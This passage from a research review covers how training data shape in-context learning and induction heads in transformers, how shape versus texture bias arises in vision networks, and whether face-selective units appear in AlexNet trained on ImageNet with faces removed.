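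Such fading is a problem for controlled rearing because an altered corpus may change when an ability appears or disappears. If a researcher tests two networks after the same number of training steps, one may have lost an ability that the other has just gained, and the difference would look like a lasting effect of the data. Testing at many checkpoints avoids this mistake.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in-context learning faded as a hybrid strategy took over, rather than pure memorisation. In this hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning, the network uses memorised pairings to choose the right label from those in the context. The hybrid shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning. In their set-up, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly on its own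 and depended on the slow growth of the strategy that later replaced it. They used a simple mathematical model of this interaction to find a set-up in which in-context learning persisted.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* gives a different account, based on a small transformer in which the parts that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent. Whether the network memorises or generalises depends on which parts learn faster. On this account, more varied training data favour in-context learning by slowing memorisation, not by exhausting the network's capacity to memorise.

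These accounts predict different results if a researcher disables the memorising components early in training. If the circuits are independent, in-context learning should still appear at roughly the same time, but if they share parts that the memorising strategy helps to build, it should appear later or not at all. Both accounts could be right about their own tasks, since the networks and data differ. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* studies fading in another artificial task, a mixture of Markov chains, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one.

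### Repeated pairs in text

The Omniglot sequences alternate images with labels, and the network predicts only one label per sequence. A language model predicts every token in text that has no such format. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) therefore replaces burstiness with two measures that apply to any token sequence.

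Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by something that followed it before. If c(w) is the number of times token w occurs in a sequence of length L, and c(b) is the number of times a pair of neighbouring tokens b occurs, then

frequency = (1/L) Σ_w max(c(w) − 1, 0)

reliability = Σ_b max(c(b) − 1, 0) / Σ_w max(c(w) − 1, 0)

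The sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran" has nine words. "The" recurs twice and "cat" once, so frequency is 3/9. Only one of those three repeats is followed by a word that followed it earlier ("the" by "cat"), so reliability is 1/3. An induction head would predict one of the three continuations correctly.

In their first experiment with repetition, Aoyama and colleagues cut real web text into chunks of 64 tokens and varied the proportion of chunks that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it did not reliably start rising earlier or later. When only 30 per cent of chunks contained repeated pairs, no induction heads formed. Selecting chunks this way keeps the sentences intact, but it may also change the subject matter, because text without repeated pairs probably has fewer names, lists and technical terms.

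To gain more control, the researchers generated their own text. They recorded how often each token follows every other token in web text, sampled new sequences from those statistics, and forced the second half of each sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer transformers, one for each combination of frequency and reliability.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed at every reliability tested except 0.1 and 0.2. When reliability was 0.1, they never formed, however frequent the repeats. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination produced an induction head. The outcome therefore depends on how often copying would give the wrong answer, as well as on the number of repeated pairs.

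The researchers fitted a curve to the final scores. The predicted score reaches one half when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

When repeats have a frequency of 0.5, producing an induction head requires a reliability of about 0.20. The required reliability rises to 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.01. Rare repeats can therefore still produce an induction head, but only if they are very predictable.

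In a last experiment, they designed the statistics from scratch to test three other properties: whether each token affected the next one, whether tokens fell into groups with similar behaviour, and whether token frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. If tokens didn't affect their successors, the prefix-matching score showed no induction heads even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying. If frequency and reliability were both 0.1, none formed in any condition. Groups and Zipfian frequencies made a difference only near the boundary between forming and not forming induction heads. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, an induction head formed only when tokens affected their successors, fell into groups and had Zipfian frequencies.

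Zipfian frequencies thus look less important here than in the Omniglot experiments. But Chan and colleagues tested whether a network could keep both strategies, while Aoyama and colleagues tested whether a particular kind of head formed at all. A skewed distribution could matter a lot for the first and little for the second.

### Do longer contexts help or hinder?

Muşat and colleagues prove that, in their simplified network, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the number of item-label pairs makes it take about four times as long. With more pairs, there are more wrong labels to attend to, so the right label contributes less to each update while the heads are still undeveloped.

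The results for web text seem to contradict this. The table gives averages over three seeds for the two-layer model that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

| Sequences per update | Context length in tokens | Updates before induction heads emerge | Tokens seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
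| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

With longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer training updates but more tokens. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they didn't form at all.

Aoyama and colleagues explain that when the context of real text is lengthened, each update covers more tokens, the context contains more repeated pairs, and the right earlier token becomes harder to find. The mathematical result isolates the last of these effects. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that longer contexts delayed learning in a task that also focuses on retrieval. The other effects were apparently stronger in the web-text runs.

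Their formula for the number of updates, U, makes it possible to separate these effects a little further. With B sequences per update and a context of C tokens,

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling C and halving B keeps the number of tokens per update the same. For this change, the formula predicts about 16 per cent fewer updates, while a fit to only the six settings in the table predicts about 8 per cent fewer. A longer context therefore seems to help slightly even without more tokens per update, presumably because it contains more repetition. The formula is least reliable at the extremes. It predicts 35 per cent fewer updates when the context grows from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, but the measured drop was 11 per cent.

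The researchers report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, and B and C are known in advance and vary greatly. On settings left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in the number of updates (U), which is still a strong result. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

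### A theory of competing circuits

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematical account from one copying task to a class of tasks in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks of tokens. One such task requires several lookups in a row, so that A leads to B and B leads to C. Another requires matching a longer phrase before copying what follows.

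The theory relies on symmetry. In a pure copying task, swapping tokens doesn't change the problem, since the model should predict "b" after "a b … a" for the same reason it should predict "v" after "u v … u". If the task also includes memorised partners, the same holds for swaps that keep partners together. Because these swaps leave the data statistically unchanged, an average update can't favour one token over another. Training can therefore change only how strongly each head performs a few basic operations, such as matching identical tokens, matching memorised partners, or looking back a given number of positions.

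Musat and colleagues prove that if a network's weights start in this form, they keep it throughout training. They call the set of such weights an invariant manifold. In-weights learning then means answering with the query's memorised partner, while in-context learning combines looking back one position with matching identical tokens. The data determine how quickly each mechanism grows, so the theory can describe the competition between them without tracking every weight.

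When several in-context circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights determined which one the network learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each circuit. Near a boundary, two seeds could produce networks that behave alike but contain different circuits.

However, a network doesn't normally start on the manifold. The researchers prove that a network on the manifold stays there during training, but they have only experimental evidence that training moves other networks toward it. Their main analysis also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of a real transformer, though they describe how to include them.

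### From synthetic sequences to ordinary text

Repetition has been important in every kind of data studied so far, including real web text. Further evidence from text is that deleting the training examples with the highest estimated influence on induction heads delays their formation. The conclusion that transformers learn to copy when copying is often right seems secure, at least at the model sizes tested.

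The exact thresholds are less likely to carry over to real text. From their runs on real text, Aoyama and colleagues guess that induction heads need a frequency of between 0.1 and 0.2 and a reliability of between 0.1 and 0.15. On the curve from their generated text, the reliability needed at those frequencies is above 0.2, even after allowing for only half of each generated sequence containing repeats. This may be because the generator made every token equally likely to repeat its earlier continuation. In real text, names and technical terms do this far more than words like "the", and a few very reliable words may be enough for an induction head to start forming. How the tokeniser splits words also matters, since the pieces of a long word follow one another almost every time the word recurs.

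The symmetry that makes the theory manageable doesn't hold for English either. Swapping "the" with "photosynthesis" throughout a corpus would leave the rule for copying unchanged but would disrupt the other patterns a language model learns at the same time. Musat's manifold may describe a copying circuit within a language model, but the theory doesn't account for how other learning could disturb that circuit.

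It is also uncertain how much the fading of in-context learning matters for language models. The Omniglot networks saw the same characters repeatedly, so memorising them eventually became useful. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and rare words that a model cannot predict from its weights alone. In the web-text runs, the prefix-matching score rose and then levelled off, but these models trained on only a billion tokens, and induction heads could persist even if a model came to rely on them less.

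Copying is also only part of what people mean by in-context learning in a large model. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations can't translate a fourth by copying. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in general. Aoyama and colleagues note that Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt have since found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, produce in-context learning when a prompt gives a few examples of a task.

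An experiment on natural text supports this broader view. In 2024 Yanda Chen and colleagues removed parallel structures from language models' training data. These are pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as two sentences that each give a person's name and birthplace. Removing them lowered in-context accuracy by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for removing random text. The drop persisted when the researchers excluded exact repetitions, so repeated word pairs can't be the only statistic that leads a model to learn from its context.

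## Retraining vision models on style-transferred images

Deleting parallel structures from text removes one regularity and leaves most of the language intact. Vision researchers have similarly used style transfer to repaint training photographs, so that an object's surface texture no longer indicates its category but its outline still does. Unlike experiments that withhold all faces, this method keeps every category in the training set.

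Texture here means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, and shape means the contours of an object. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which one a network used. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The network's answer, "cat" or "elephant", then shows whether it used shape or texture.

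Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these images by combining 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, all from 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on an icon for its category. Four convolutional networks classified the same images after training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The measure is

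shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A score above 50 per cent is called a shape bias and a score below it a texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports results for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The network gave the shape's category for 11.7 per cent of such images and the texture's category for 48.4 per cent. Its score was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent, which is a texture bias. The other 39.9 per cent of its answers matched neither category and don't affect the score.

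In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent, with ResNet-50 at 22.1.

### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because of their training data, since small patches of texture are nearly enough to classify ImageNet. BagNet-9, a network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't learn how they are arranged, has the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of photographs. A network that can classify images without shape might not learn to use it. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434.

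The style-transfer method, by Xun Huang and Serge Belongie, works on the photograph's activations inside a network that can already process images. Each filter in a layer produces a map, with one activation for each position in the picture. The method replaces each activation x with

x′ = σₚ · (x − μ) / σ + μₚ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map for the photograph, and μₚ and σₚ are those for the painting. Suppose a filter that detects fine stripes has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on the painting. An activation of 3 becomes 8, and an activation of 1 becomes 2. A second network then turns the new activations back into a picture. The picture has more stripes overall than the photograph, but they are strongest in the same places, so the object's layout mostly survives.

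The painting is chosen independently of the label, so the new texture can't help a network predict the label. The old texture is mostly gone too. On stylised images, BagNet-9, which classifies using 9×9-pixel patches, had the right label in its top five 10.0 per cent of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0 per cent. Random guessing would give 0.5 per cent, so the patches kept a little information about the category.

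ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent after training on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues had made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so the rise can't be due just to the network learning the quirks of one method.

The retrained network started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting from scratch, so this was not quite a controlled-rearing experiment. The network may have kept its old features and changed only how it used them. Its earlier training also weakens the conclusion by Geirhos and colleagues that features learned from stylised images generalise well to natural ones. The retrained network had the right label in its top five for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, while the ordinary network did so for only 16.4 per cent of stylised ones, but the retrained network had already trained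 on ordinary photographs.

The table compares four ResNet-50s. Accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs for which the network's best guess was right. Corruption error, where lower is better, is measured on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. The researchers used none of these kinds of damage in training.

| Training images | Accuracy | Corruption error |
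|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy by 16 points. Training on a mix of stylised images and ordinary photographs avoided most of this loss and gave the most robust network. Finishing the training with ordinary photographs gave the best accuracy, slightly above that of a network trained only on photographs, but lost more than a third of the gain in robustness.

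### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Style transfer changes images drastically, and Hermann and colleagues looked for milder causes of texture bias. They first checked whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify conflict images by either shape or texture. In one set of images, a large letter was built from small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter, so the convolutional architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning shape.

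They then trained networks on ordinary ImageNet and varied one thing at a time. The largest effects came from data augmentation, which alters each training image at random every time the network sees it. The usual alteration is a random crop that may keep as little as 8 per cent of the picture. Such a crop often cuts through the object's outline but leaves plenty of fur or feathers. Always cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent and also raised the scores of three other architectures.

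A network can also become shape-biased without training on style-transferred images. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise all raised shape bias, and the effects added up. A ResNet-50 trained with all three scored 36.1 per cent, or 48.7 per cent if the crops also kept at least 64 per cent of the picture. Applying the alterations more often and training three times as long raised the score to 62.2 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

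The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues took a network that had learned, without category labels, to predict how far an image had been rotated. They froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers to classify. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 for a network trained on labels throughout. The bias was higher mainly because the network gave fewer texture answers, 29.8 per cent compared with 48.2. Its share of shape answers was almost the same, at 14.2 per cent compared with 13.5. SimCLR, one of the label-free methods also used in the chick's chamber experiment, reached a shape bias of 37.0 per cent. An ordinary classifier trained with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4, so the augmentations probably explain more of the effect than the objective does.

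Changing the architecture usually had small effects. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution scored 20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the convolutional version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent, so all three still favoured texture. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most, which agrees with the result of training on style-transferred images.

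### What changes inside the network

A texture-biased network could lack information about shape, or it could have the information and not use it. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on the activations of ordinary ImageNet networks to recover the two categories in a conflict image. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a probe recovered the shape's category 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture's 65.6 per cent (chance is 6.25 per cent). Near the end of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 and 80.9 per cent. Accuracy for shape then fell in the final layers of both networks. Ordinary training therefore produces much information about shape that has little effect on the network's answers.

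In *Shape or Texture* (2021), Amirul Islam, Matthew Kowal and colleagues counted the units that code for shape and for texture. They classed a unit as coding for shape if it responded similarly to two images that share a shape but differ in texture, and for texture if the reverse held. A count alone can't show whether a network with more shape units carries better information about shape, because many units may carry the same information and later layers may not use it. The researchers therefore also tried to recover an object's outline and category pixel by pixel from the activations, and ran separate tests that targeted the shape and texture units.

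Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence about retraining in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. They took a network trained on ordinary images and retrained only the scale and shift of its normalisation layers on stylised ones. These two numbers per filter set how strong its output is, and make up a tiny fraction of the network's weights. Changing them was enough to raise shape bias considerably. They conclude that ordinary networks already learn shape features but give them little weight.

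If so, the rise from 22 to 81 per cent may largely reflect features that the network had already learned from ordinary photographs and began to rely on when trained on stylised ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because scaling and shifting filters in every layer can also create new combinations of features in later layers. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues reported in 2020 that training only these scales and shifts can turn a network with random weights into a passable classifier. A cleaner experiment would train separate networks from scratch on stylised and ordinary images, with several seeds each, and compare how well probes recover shape at each layer. If probes recovered shape equally well from both until the last few layers, the stylised images would have changed how the networks use shape features, not how they form them.

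### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the added robustness to shape, reasoning that noise or rain disturbs a texture but leaves an outline recognisable. Their results only partly support this. The network trained on stylised images alone did better than the ordinary network on noise (an error of 71.2 against 79.8 for one common type) but worse on out-of-focus images (88.8 against 74.7), and overall it was no more robust. Its low accuracy on undamaged photographs explains some of this, but the added robustness clearly depended on more than removing texture.

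Stylising images makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces. Mummadi and colleagues separated these two effects using edge maps, which are line drawings extracted automatically from the photographs. Edge maps contain shape and almost no texture, but they all look alike in style.

The experiment used 20 ImageNet categories and an 18-layer network. Networks given altered images trained first on those alone, then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. The network trained only on ordinary photographs classified 63 of 400 conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for the network trained with stylised photographs and 155 for the one trained with edge maps. The last two were about equally accurate on undamaged images. Training with stylised photographs considerably improved robustness, but training with edge maps gave no consistent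 robustness benefit, even though it raised shape bias at least as much.

Mummadi and colleagues found the highest shape bias when they applied painting styles to the edge maps, which left no natural texture. Robustness was highest when they blended these stylised edges half and half with the original photographs, which restored the texture and greatly reduced shape bias. They conclude that varied styles cause the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. A higher shape bias is clearly not enough to make a network robust, although the study used only twenty categories and relying on shape could still help against particular kinds of image damage.

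### The challenge to texture bias

All these scores come from images in which two cues disagree, so they may not show what a network depends on when it classifies other images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the forced choice measures which cue is more conspicuous. The test also leaves out colour and other cues, and it is hard to apply to medical scans or satellite pictures.

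They also object to the images. The "texture" of a chair or a clock includes colour and pieces of the object's shape. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. This favours texture in a network that pools evidence from all positions. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

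Geirhos and colleagues had run a control relevant to the background problem, in which they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. This weakened the networks' texture bias, as the objection predicts, though people still followed shape more than the networks did. The icons are a less convincing explanation for the human results, because people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and pick the texture's category. However, they were using the same icons, which could still have influenced their answers.

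Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts of the object, or local shape. They suppress texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to grey. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories, and replaced the icons with written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

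| Tested | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed but lost nearly three-quarters of it when local shape was disrupted. Modern training of the same architecture, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, nearly halved that loss. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape.

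The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more to these networks than global shape, and for the basic ResNet-50, smoothing the texture did slightly more harm than disrupting global shape. The studies differ largely over what to call information that falls between texture and global shape, such as an eye or the edge of an ear. Both groups also reject the idea that the architecture determines the bias.

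Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each from everyday photography, medical imaging and remote sensing. Because the datasets have different numbers of categories, they rescaled the scores:

rescaled accuracy = (altered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A network with ten categories would score 10 per cent by chance, so if its accuracy drops from 90 to 50 per cent, it keeps (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of its ability. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape did the most damage, while smoothing texture and removing colour did little. Medical networks varied more. Most depended heavily on colour, as expected for stained tissue and skin, but the one for chest X-rays couldn't, because the images are already grey. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, which distinguishes a field from a housing estate, and they also lost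 accuracy without colour. These results support the view that the data determine which cues a network uses, but they are weaker evidence than retraining on repainted images, because the datasets differ in far more than their textures.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter isolates a cue completely. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and smoothing leaves some texture behind. A network whose training included similar alterations may perform better for that reason alone. They also note that brief exposures and 16 categories are a narrow test of human vision.

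A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. On the researchers' own measures, where an unaltered image scores 1, smoothing reduced texture to 0.52 and shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid reduced shape to 0.18. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

### Two replies

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the doses equal. They describe each image by simple measurements of its patterns at different scales, without using a neural network. They then compute J, the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread within categories, and define the damage from an alteration as

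damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

The experiment blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that texture matters more to them than shape.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations they matched, replacing shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. In a pilot test at one fixed strength of each, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 per cent under warping. The choice of alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blurring also harmed shape, reducing its two measures to 0.79 and 0.57 of their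 original values, while warping left about 0.81 of the texture. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and measurements they used.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, share many of Burgert's doubts about conflict images but don't think suppression resolves them. They also criticise the shape-bias ratio because it gives the same score to a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right as to one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. Restricting the answers to 16 categories is also misleading, because a network whose top prediction is "rabbit" may be credited with "cat". When all of ImageNet's labels were allowed, convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent.

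Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the right label, so a right label in second place scores one half. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But the researchers chose the categories partly so that both cues would be easy to recognise, which may push the result towards balance. They also judged the benchmark by whether it gave the results they expected from various training methods, so it is weak evidence against those expectations.

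The dispute matters less for the retraining experiment than for claims about ordinary networks. If a test exaggerates texture bias, it should do so for both networks, so a rise from 22 to 81 per cent still means that the altered data changed the network's answers. The rise doesn't show how much the network depends on shape in ordinary photographs. Running the suppression tests on networks trained from scratch with and without stylised images would help measure this.

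### Training on an infant's view

Stylised photographs don't look like what children see. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues instead altered training images to imitate how human sight matures. A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and poor in colour. The researchers combined decades of measurements into curves showing how vision changes from birth to age 25, then used them to alter the images to match the simulated age. In one version, each pass through the training data represented two months of development.

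They imitated poor acuity by blurring. For an image 224 pixels wide, vision of 20/600, which is thirty times worse than normal, corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and normal vision to about 0.3. They reduced colour by mixing the image with a grey copy. For contrast, they split the image into waves of different widths and deleted those weaker than

threshold = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

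P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, C is contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ set the strength of the effect and how fast it fades. A newborn's threshold is high, so only strong patterns remain, which mostly carry the overall layout.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. A mild version of the developmental training raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90 per cent, close to the human range. The mild version's results show that a gradual change need not do the lasting harm to accuracy that Achille and colleagues found with early blur. Networks given the developmental training also withstood most kinds of image damage better.

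Lu and colleagues then trained networks with each combination of the three changes, an approach they call controlled rearing. Shape bias was 73 per cent with contrast development alone, compared with 41 per cent for acuity alone and 85 per cent for all three together. They conclude that contrast matters most, although earlier studies had focused on blur. Each condition had only one seed, but the 32-point gap between contrast and acuity is probably too large to be chance.

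The strengths of the changes are again hard to compare. The researchers tried several values of β and λ, which affect only contrast, and picked versions for their balance of shape bias and accuracy. Their blur followed the human measurements and had no adjustable strength. Deleting weak waves also removes a lot of fine detail, since fine patterns in photographs tend to be weak. The contrast condition may have done better partly because it suppressed texture more.

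A further test suggests that high shape scores can have different causes. In each test image, the parts of a natural scene are arranged to form an abstract shape that can be seen only by taking in the whole picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the shape 8.7 per cent of the time and one trained on stylised ImageNet 14.3 per cent, while the strongest developmental version reached 36.2 per cent. In plots of the networks' internal activations, the style-trained network grouped the images mainly by scene, and only the developmental networks grouped them by the hidden shape. Stylised training can therefore make a network follow outlines in conflict images without making it good at combining distant parts of a picture.

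Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the changes mattered by shuffling the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same range of image quality at random times. Shape bias was lower than with the natural order, especially later in training. Early experience could explain the difference, as it does in animals with critical periods. The last images seen could also explain it, because training in the natural order ended on sharp images like those in the test, while shuffled training included degraded images throughout. Training both networks on the same sharp images at the end would separate the two explanations.

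## Face-selective units in networks that never saw faces

Removing a whole category of training images is more like raising monkeys without faces than blurring or repainting photographs is. Researchers have found units that respond most to faces in networks trained without faces, and even in untrained networks, although nobody built anything about faces into the starting weights. The lack of built-in information about faces should make the result easier to interpret in networks than in monkeys.

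### Taking the faces out of ImageNet

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed images with faces from ImageNet and trained AlexNet from scratch on the rest. A face-detection program screened the photographs, and two people then checked them separately. The researchers dropped an image if either person saw a human or other primate face in it, even a partial or upside-down one, or saw a cartoon or object with human features. They then dropped every category with fewer than 640 images left, about half the usual number. The training set shrank from 1,281,167 images in 1,000 categories to 662,619 images in 736.

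The rule did not cover other animals. More than a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so the training images probably included thousands of faces with two eyes above a nose and mouth. The network could have learned about human faces indirectly from these, and a stricter test would remove them too.

The reference model was a ready-made AlexNet from the PyTorch library, trained on all 1,000 categories and nearly twice as many images. Differences between the two networks may therefore come partly from the amount and variety of training data.

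### What the deprived network could do

AlexNet can only choose among the categories it was trained on, so Xu and colleagues attached a new classifier to the output of its last convolutional layer. They trained this classifier on 70 images from each of 205 categories, including faces. They trained a second classifier to identify 133 people, using 250 photographs of each. They repeated both tests with ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network.

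| Network | Faces recognised among 205 categories | People identified among 133 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, no faces | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, no faces | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 96.0% | 59.8% |

Guessing would score below 1 per cent on either test. The deprived networks were slightly worse at recognising that something was a face but better at telling people apart. Different faces produced more similar activations in the ordinary AlexNet. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains both results, because it would make faces easier to separate from objects but harder to separate from one another. Their significance test for the difference in AlexNet compares 133 people within one pair of networks, so it doesn't account for variation between seeds. The similar result in ResNet-18 is better evidence that the difference is real.

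Only the convolutional layers were trained without faces. The second classifier learned from 33,250 labelled photographs of faces, so the experiment shows that the deprived layers' output contains enough information to tell people apart, given plenty of examples. It doesn't show that training on objects put that information there, because an untrained network can also score well on such tests, as the 34-layer network in the chick experiments did. Xu and colleagues did not test an untrained network.

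### Two selective channels

Xu and colleagues also looked for individual channels that responded most strongly to faces. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, and each produces a channel, which is a 13-by-13 map of responses. They averaged each channel's responses over the map and called the channel face-selective if its average was significantly higher for faces than for the highest of the 204 other categories.

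Two channels in the deprived AlexNet passed, compared with four in the ordinary one. The selectivity ratio, which is the response to faces divided by the next-highest response, averaged 1.29 in the deprived network and 3.63 in the ordinary one. Even the least selective of the ordinary network's four channels, at 1.43, had a higher ratio than either channel in the deprived network.

This ratio depends on only two categories. A channel that gave 10 to faces, 9 to dogs and 1 to everything else would have a ratio of just 1.11, although its response to faces was almost ten times its average response to the other categories. The researchers therefore also measured how widely each channel responded, using lifetime sparseness:

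S = (Σᵢ rᵢ / n)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / n)

Here rᵢ is the average response to category i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and n is the number of categories. S is 1 if all the responses are equal and 1/n if only one category gets a response, so a lower value means greater selectivity. S averaged 0.71 in the deprived network and 0.25 in the ordinary one. On both measures, the deprived network's channels responded to many things, and somewhat more strongly to faces.

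Xu and colleagues trained five more deprived AlexNets to check that the channels had not appeared by chance in one run. Each had one or two face-selective channels, again less selective than those of the ordinary network. In all the deprived networks, these channels also responded more to faces than to tools in a separate set of pictures from brain-scanning research. The evidence for the channels comes only from AlexNet, because the paper reports accuracy but no count of selective channels for ResNet-18.

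One or two channels is not many, since slightly more than one of the 256 would respond most strongly to faces if each channel's top category were picked at random from the 205. The required lead over the second-ranked category and the stronger response to faces in the second set of pictures both make a chance result less likely. But without counts for other withheld categories, it isn't clear that the result is specific to faces.

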